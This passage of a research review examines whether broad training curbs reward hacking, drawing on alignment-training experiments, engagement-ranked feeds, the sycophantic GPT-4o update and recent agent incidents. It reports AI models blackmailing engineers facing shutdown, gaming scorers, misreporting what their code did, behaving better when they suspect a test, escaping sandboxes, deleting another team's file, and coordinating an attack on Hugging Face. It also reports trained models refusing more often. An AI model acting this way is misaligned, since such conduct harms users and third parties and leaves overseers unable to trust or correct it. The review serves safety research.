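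The trait rewards used criteria written for each conversation, so some of their advantage may come from more precise feedback. The experiments also did not include a model trained on one trait across many subjects. The results therefore show that the content of the reward matters, but not that fifteen traits work better than two. They also do not show that twelve subjects work better than one, because the average gains for the health-only model and the broader model come from different sets of evaluations.

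There is also only weak evidence that good conduct is a single trait that training can raise everywhere. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, the average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance, but left most of it unexplained. Even two evaluations of reward hacking did not correlate strongly.

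### How much of the gain was caution

A model can avoid lying or cheating by refusing the task. In the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Refusal is sometimes the right response to a harmful request, but it would be undesirable for a model to improve its honesty score mainly by refusing more often.

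Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on questions that neither had refused. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those evaluations measure traits that the training rewarded, and leaving them out reduces the average gain to about 0.061.

The gains on two evaluations disappeared. Scores went from 0.549 to 0.551 for avoiding scheming and from 0.613 to 0.610 for avoiding deception in written reasoning. The score on impossible coding tasks still rose from 0.145 to 0.364, so refusals don't explain that improvement.

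The coding result is also less secure because a separate test found almost no improvement. That test again used impossible coding tasks, this time to see whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. The baseline cheated 49.7% of the time and the trait-trained model 47.3%. The researchers do not explain why the improvement was large in one test and negligible in the other, so the evidence that trait training reduces reward hacking remains inconsistent.

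The trait scores are also proxies. A model could learn to sound candid about its uncertainty without getting better at judging it, just as the models trained on medical rubrics learned to include more facts while becoming less accurate. The gains on outside evaluations make it less likely that this explains all of the improvement, because those evaluations used different graders. But many of the graders are language models, which may all give higher scores to careful-sounding answers.

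### Resistance to later pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour survives attempts to undo it by placing a prompt before each conversation that steered the models towards inaccurate and misleading medical guidance. Averaged over five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not just learned to ignore such prompts.

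They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. The trait-trained model's score on HealthBench fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the comparison model's, which fell by 0.35. But on the evaluation of general misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by only 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36.

However, the comparison model in this test came from before the whole round of reinforcement learning, so the trait-trained model had received both the trait conversations and a large amount of ordinary training that the comparison model lacked. The researchers acknowledge that heavy reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's existing habits harder to change. A simple and useful next step would be to fine-tune the compute-matched baseline they already had on the same bad advice, which could separate the two effects.

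### Training on the test, or on something unlike it

The health-only model improved on evaluations that looked nothing like its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training data that resembled the test with data that did not. The aim was to repair a specific failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In invented scenarios, a model working as a company's agent sometimes blackmailed an engineer after learning that he planned to shut it down and finding evidence of his affair.

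Anthropic's explanation resembles the one for the reward-hacking model that behaved well in chats but badly with tools. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so the model had little guidance on how to behave as an agent. It seems to have relied instead on what it learned in pretraining about AI in dramatic stories. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

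The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, kept only the responses in which the AI declined to use them, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

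| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation removed only a third of the misbehaviour. A second set of responses worked better. The researchers generated it by prompting a model to think about its values, then removed the prompt before training so that Claude learned from the responses alone. Both sets of responses turned down the unethical option, but the second set also explained why.

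The researchers also tried choosing responses with the preference model that Anthropic used as a reward in RLHF. This worked even less well than filtering out bad actions, and they think the model's scores were a poor proxy for good behaviour in these scenarios.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. For example, a power grid's head of cybersecurity asks whether automatic defences should act without human approval more often, since attacks now move faster than his analysts. Claude discusses how to respond faster while keeping people in charge of the most serious decisions. Claude uses no tools in these conversations, and nobody threatens to replace it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and produced better results on a wider automated audit of Claude's behaviour.

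One interpretation is that the test-like scenarios let a model succeed by learning a narrow rule, such as "don't take the tempting option when someone is about to shut you down". That rule would not help it decide what to tell an engineer about a power grid. A model would find it harder to give advice on many different dilemmas without weighing the considerations that also count against blackmail. In the earlier CoinRun experiments, too, the useful training situations were those in which a shallow rule would fail.

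The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, training on the advice reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%, so being unlike the test was not enough on its own. The two kinds of data also differed in several ways, including who faced the dilemma and how varied the problems were, so the comparison does not show which difference made the advice so efficient.

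Another experiment isolates breadth of situations more cleanly. Anthropic's standard reinforcement-learning environments for harmlessness mostly contained a harmful request with little or no system prompt. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of these environments but kept the users' messages the same. The tools were never useful for the task, so the setting looked more like agentic work while the model's decision stayed the same. With these changes, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

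### Explaining the reasons beforehand

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one explanation. Anthropic researchers have tried to control which explanation a model learns by teaching it the intended one first. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a *midtraining* stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a model trains on varied synthetic documents about its *model spec*, a written description of how it should behave and why.

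In their simplest demonstration, they trained one small model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things. They trained another on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models identically on conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

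Both models were trained on the same cheese data, so that data could not have produced the difference between them. The extra documents determined which of two equally good explanations the model applied in new situations. A designer can therefore use the same ambiguity that causes goal misgeneralisation to influence how a model generalises. Narrow fine-tuning can also have broad effects when the model has already learned an explanation that connects a narrow preference with a wider value. The method will spread a bad value just as readily if someone writes it into the spec.

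Li and colleagues then tested two open models with 32 billion parameters in scenarios where a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

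Neither stage alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. Models midtrained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach comparable results. This advantage shrank as the fine-tuning set grew, and at the largest sizes Qwen3 reached almost zero misbehaviour with or without midtraining if its fine-tuning data included written reasoning. Harder tests would be needed to tell whether midtraining still helps a model that receives as much later training as a commercial one.

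The same researchers compared two ways of extending a spec of five basic rules. One version explained the reasons behind each rule, while another of equal length added many more specific rules. Both reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the frequency of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

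Kutasov and colleagues found similar benefits from training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the model fully adopted the character in the documents, and it still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

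### Tests by other teams

Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash. It wrote its own list of good traits and produced its own documents and conversations, so this tests the general approach and is not an exact replication. Fine-tuning on conversations in which users wanted advice gave mild to significant improvements on all four safety evaluations, which included agentic tasks and five-turn conversations in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. Midtraining helped on most of the evaluations, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities.

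The team's failures are also evidence about breadth. The team trained Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and every training example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If every example shows a situation that calls for a trait, the model can do well in training by always displaying it. Mixing in ordinary conversations, where the trait would be out of place, helped prevent such problems.

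An earlier test at OpenAI had mostly negative results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports training one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behaved well, and another copy on documents in which they behaved badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, the first copy still did better on questions resembling the documents. The two were usually similar in more realistic chats, and neither differed clearly on agentic tasks from a model trained without such documents. The copy trained on documents about bad behaviour sometimes behaved better than the other.

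This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's documents described good and bad choices but did not teach a spec, and the researchers deliberately left out any later safety training. Li and colleagues had also found that documents worked well only when combined with examples of good behaviour. But the OpenAI experiment suggests that training on varied documents about good AI may not be enough. Jose and Stastny mention another experiment, in which Khursheed and co-authors added synthetic documents to fine-tuning on a constitution. The documents did not improve alignment and made conditional misalignment more common.

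Timing may explain some of the disagreement. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and inserted short moral reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The same reflections appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only near the end for others. Starting early improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, but starting late did not. On one measure of risky choices, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model.

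The reflections were the same, so this difference comes from when they appeared in training, not from how varied they were. This fits Brown and Young's finding that small agents keep what they learned first. But late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. Both models were far smaller than commercial ones, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

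### Models that recognise a test

All these results come from evaluations. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave well for that reason, and then behave differently in ordinary use. This *evaluation awareness* is a serious rival explanation for the apparent benefits of alignment training. Developers invent unusual moral dilemmas for training, and testers invent similar ones to check whether the training worked, so a model could learn to behave better in such dilemmas than it does elsewhere.

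Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most worrying case. Anthropic trained only two commercial models, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built to resemble the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models, which did not receive that training. A reader of Herd's proposal had cited Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise tests.

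Two explanations fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to recognise artificial tests, in which case it might still blackmail a real engineer. Or it may have sincerely learned not to blackmail or sabotage, but little beyond that, in which case it would refuse. Blackmail scores cannot show which explanation is right, and under either one they make the model look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it weakens developers' ability to detect misalignment without reducing misalignment much.

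The advice data is less open to this objection because it taught Claude nothing about the form of the test. All the models in the *Teaching Claude Why* experiments had also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have remembered it from there. But a capable model might still suspect a test when it finds evidence of an affair in a fictional company's inbox. The better results on the wider audit are reassuring only to the extent that its scenarios were harder to recognise as tests.

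Jagadeesh and colleagues gave the strongest answer, because 16 of their 53 evaluations used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. If the reported average of 9.1 covers all 53 evaluations, the other 37 gained about 11.5 points on average, roughly three times as much. Real conversations may offer less room for improvement than tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the difference would also appear if awareness of being tested had inflated the other results, and the researchers accept that it could have contributed.

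Li and colleagues' announcement of their method gives misbehaviour rates but not how often the models suspected a test. Such suspicion can't easily explain their cheese experiment, since a model that knows it is being tested has no reason to favour affordable fashion over American culture. It could more easily explain the email-agent results. OpenAI says its midtraining experiment did not control for evaluation awareness, and Google DeepMind used automated checks to make its test conversations more realistic.

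Researchers could measure the problem more directly by making two versions of each test that pose the same decision, one obviously artificial and one built from real records. If alignment training improves behaviour only in the artificial version, the model has learned to behave well in obvious tests. Researchers would still need to check that the model cannot distinguish the realistic version from ordinary use, which becomes harder as models improve.

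### Where the reward favours cheating

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that they neither claim nor believe that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. The methods teach a model how to behave in a dilemma, but do not correct a flawed reward. The researchers say that developers also need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

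As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model initially cheats on 10% of coding tasks, that alignment training would reduce this to 1%, and that each round of reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks doubles the odds of cheating. The model would reach a 50% cheating rate after a little over three rounds without the alignment training, and after between six and seven with it. The tenfold reduction in initial cheating therefore delays that point by about three and a half rounds. The outcome would be different if the model never tried to cheat, because reinforcement learning cannot reward an action that never occurs.

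Training a model on documents about reward hacking can also make it start cheating sooner. Jose and Stastny used texts that presented reward hacking as acceptable and described how the exploits worked. Nearly every run of the resulting model was cheating within 10 to 15 training steps, sooner and more reliably than the original model. Teaching a model about reward hacking so that it understands the problem may also teach it which exploits to try.

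OpenAI's trait experiment comes closest to testing whether good conduct can persist under a flawed reward, because the conversations made up only 5% of training and the rest was the usual tasks, which may well have contained exploitable flaws. But the researchers did not report how often either model exploited such flaws during training, and their two measurements on impossible coding tasks disagree. They could test this more directly by adding the same conversations to coding environments with known exploits, such as those MacDiarmid and co-authors used, and counting how often each model cheats as training continues.

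## What deployed systems show

Hundreds of millions of people use narrow and broad AI systems that companies trained on imperfect proxies. These systems face commercial pressure and unpredictable users, which few experiments can imitate. But each company chose its own proxy, tasks and training methods, so nobody has varied breadth while holding everything else fixed.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

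Social media feeds are probably the most widely used narrow systems with a doubtful proxy. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with each one in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for at least two minutes. If the aim is to show people what they want to see, engagement is an imperfect proxy, because people also stop to read things that annoy them.

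Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap with 806 American Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis.

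The table compares the ranked feed with the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation of answers about the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
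| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and slightly less wanted. If the answers followed bell curves, the average political tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than 77% of those in the chronological feed and less wanted than 57% of them. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the algorithm was working as measured by the proxy.

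In one sense, this training was already broad, since the algorithm ranked tweets on every subject for a wide range of people and predicted ten kinds of behaviour. But all ten were forms of engagement, so they could still share an error.

Users' stated preferences are also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by their participants' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

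The audit also captured only one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. It cannot show that the feed changed anyone's politics. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on users' general hostility to the other side over up to three months. So the audit supports Ngo's suspicion about what newsfeeds promote, but leaves open whether they steer society towards polarisation.

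A narrow system can improve through a better objective, without becoming any broader. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers designed a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and constant posters, and more to constructive discussion. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform. Companies may be slow to adopt such objectives, however. 404 Media (2026) reported on a newer study which found that X's feed still put engagement above everything else.

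### Chess engines and chest scans

Chess engines are narrower than feeds, but their developers have a much better measure, because they want the engine to win and the rules determine who has won. The engine uses a proxy during search. It cannot search to the end of most games, so it must estimate which positions are good. Searching millions of positions for the highest estimate puts a lot of Goodhart pressure on the estimates. But developers can play thousands of games between a new version and the old one, and keep the new version only if it wins more often. Any flaw in the estimates that loses games can therefore show up in the results.

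This success depends on the objective as well as the measure. If a company wanted an engine to teach beginners, the number of games it won would be a poor measure of how much its pupils learned. It also helps that the engine can only make legal moves. A general agent that played by running commands on a computer might be able to change the recorded position instead.

Other narrow systems fail even when the training signal is accurate. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan. This helped in training because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, but the networks did much worse on scans from unfamiliar sources. The failure is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to reward hacking,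 Rogero's term for it, because the labels could be perfectly accurate and training on scans in which the hospital did not predict disease might have corrected it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

ChatGPT is broad in all three senses, yet OpenAI withdrew an update to it because of a proxy much like Twitter's. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

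OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Training already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

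An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from user ratings, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8. Both cases use the same two signals, and only the weights differ. Adding a signal broadens the reward, but it can reduce the weight on the signals that were preventing a particular fault.

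OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release specifically measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which answers people preferred, so it probably missed the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

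Ngo had argued that the evidence people use to decide on deployment could reveal that a system had learned to game feedback that is easier to collect. The testers' judgement was evidence of this kind, and it correctly suggested a problem. OpenAI released the system anyway because it gave more weight to the quantitative results.

Rogero recounts a case that began with a much narrower reward. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company then trained new models on some of the resulting answers, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins far too often. The models' other, broader training did not remove this habit, which was harmless and easy to notice. A less noticeable preference could have spread in the same way for longer.

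### Models that know they are cheating

The best-known early examples of reward hacking came from narrow agents. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. It had no information indicating that its designers wanted it to race. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, argues in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a lack of such information does not explain reward hacking by modern language models.

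METR gave OpenAI's o3 model programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which it gamed the scoring. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program, but its program found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably defended what it had done.

Instructions did little to stop the cheating. METR tested five versions of the instructions for one task, with 20 attempts each. According to the results that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts both with the original instructions and when told not to cheat. When told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95%, though with so few attempts the increase could be chance.

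Broad pretraining had evidently enabled o3 to identify some of its own solutions as unwanted, as Millidge would expect, but o3 produced them anyway.

METR suggested that training models to follow people's intentions in more diverse environments might be enough to stop them exploiting automatically scored tasks. MacDiarmid et al. later reported some success with more varied safety training. But METR expected similar exploitation wherever models train on rewards, including attempts to convince a judge that an answer is good.

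An experiment that Rogero summarises gives more direct evidence on Christiano's question of whether models follow instructions or seek high ratings. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research told o3 what its users, its developers and the grading program each preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and it did so more as training progressed. This fits Christiano's prediction for one model, but it doesn't show how a model trained on fewer tasks would have behaved.

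Some misbehaviour also occurs in ordinary work. Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of people using coding agents. It looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened checks on their work, and found high rates of both. It judged nearly 2% of the transcripts in one collection to contain flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### When cheating distorts the measurement

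By 2026, AI models cheated often enough to make some measurements of their ability almost meaningless. METR often summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

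| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The largest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the smallest, and METR did not regard any of them as robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes most of the evidence about long tasks. The same problem would affect comparisons of narrow and broad systems by score, because the system that cheats more could appear more capable.

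METR also examined the most capable internal models at four companies in early 2026 (*Progress Report*, 2026). According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of the successful runs on that study's hardest tasks involved cheating.

METR nevertheless found some reassurance in how obvious GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was. If OpenAI could detect and report this misbehaviour, it could probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

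### The Hugging Face attack and a shelved release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study the agents' records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

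Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents also expected the program to check how they had reached each answer, but as far as the investigators know, it did not.

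One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who predicted in 2022 that broadly trained models would learn how their graders work and exploit them. The incident matches that prediction more closely than any of the experiments with small agents do. It also required abilities that come with broad training, including reasoning about a grader and coordinating in writing with hundreds of other agents.

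It is weaker evidence for her further claim that such models would seize power to serve their own ambitions, since the agents seem to have mainly wanted to pass a test. But some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results would help the others, so the simplest account, that each agent sought only its own score, doesn't fully fit either.

Nobody has publicly established which part of training produced this behaviour. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months during training, and argues that this success reinforced the habit. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing models trained with and without those episodes. The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific training runs caused such misbehaviour. The Hugging Face investigators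 had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Evidence from outside training stopped this release, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. But a model can exceed its authority without gaming a score, so the decision alone doesn't show that a flawed reward was responsible. In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version.

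### Cheating rates across generations

Several measurements from late 2026 suggest that the newest models cheat much less. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to contain them. Most of the test's 1,800 or more scenarios could not be solved inside the sandbox. Anthropic counted how often each model used files or login details outside it.

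The security company Gray Swan tests models from several developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent assigned to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports several of the results.

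The table gives both sets of results as percentages. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| Model | Went outside Anthropic's sandbox | Cheated in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 / Fable 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
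| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 62.8 |

Every model here is broad compared with a game-playing agent or a newsfeed, yet Gray Swan's highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times its lowest. The breadth these models share therefore does not determine how often a model cheats. The differences might come from how the companies trained their models to behave, how exploitable the training tasks were, or how capable the models are, but the published rates cannot separate these explanations. In Anthropic's test, the rate fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but this does not show which change in training was responsible.

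Part of the improvement may also be confined to tests. Anthropic found that its 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which it said makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that added a sentence to one task saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

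On a wider set of tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss. At first the grader seemed to have flagged honest answers, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed what its programs did. METR warned about this sort of change in June, though a few days of work on one model can't show how common it is.

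### Why these cases cannot settle the comparison

The cases show that broad training has not been enough to prevent reward hacking, and that a narrow system with a good measure can avoid serious problems. They cannot show whether a broad system would game a given proxy more or less than a narrow one.

Broad systems are more capable, and Pan and his co-authors found in simulations that greater capability can help a system either do the task or exploit the score. Results for language models vary. Rogero notes two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. *SpecBench* found that more capable models generally cheated less.

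Broad systems also do harder tasks, which affects how often they cheat even when training stays the same. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but found it more than 43 times as common on another, which implies a rate of at least 30%. The second set was harder, and it also let the model see how the scoring worked. Since one model's rate can change that much between sets of tasks, comparing a narrow system on easy tasks with a broad one on hard tasks would be very weak evidence about the effect of breadth.

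The amount of scrutiny differs too. METR could read o3's written plans and have another model search its records for cheating, though when METR tried two detection methods on an earlier model, one found three of the five total cases and the other found four. A newsfeed produces no written plans, and outsiders can learn what it promotes only by recruiting users, as Milli and her colleagues did. A fault in ChatGPT quickly becomes public. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. A system may have more reported failures partly because more people are looking for them.

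Deployed broad systems have no matched narrow counterparts. The closest pair is Twitter's feed and the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, since both learned from users' immediate reactions. But the feed chooses among existing posts while GPT-4o writes new replies, and researchers measured their faults in different ways. No company sells a coding agent that has never learned from ordinary text, because such an agent could hardly understand a request.

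A matched pair of systems would be easier to build for feeds. A platform could train one ranking system from scratch and another from a broadly pretrained language model, using the same engagement data and the same amount of computation. It could then randomly assign each user to one of the two systems and ask both groups which posts they had wanted to see.
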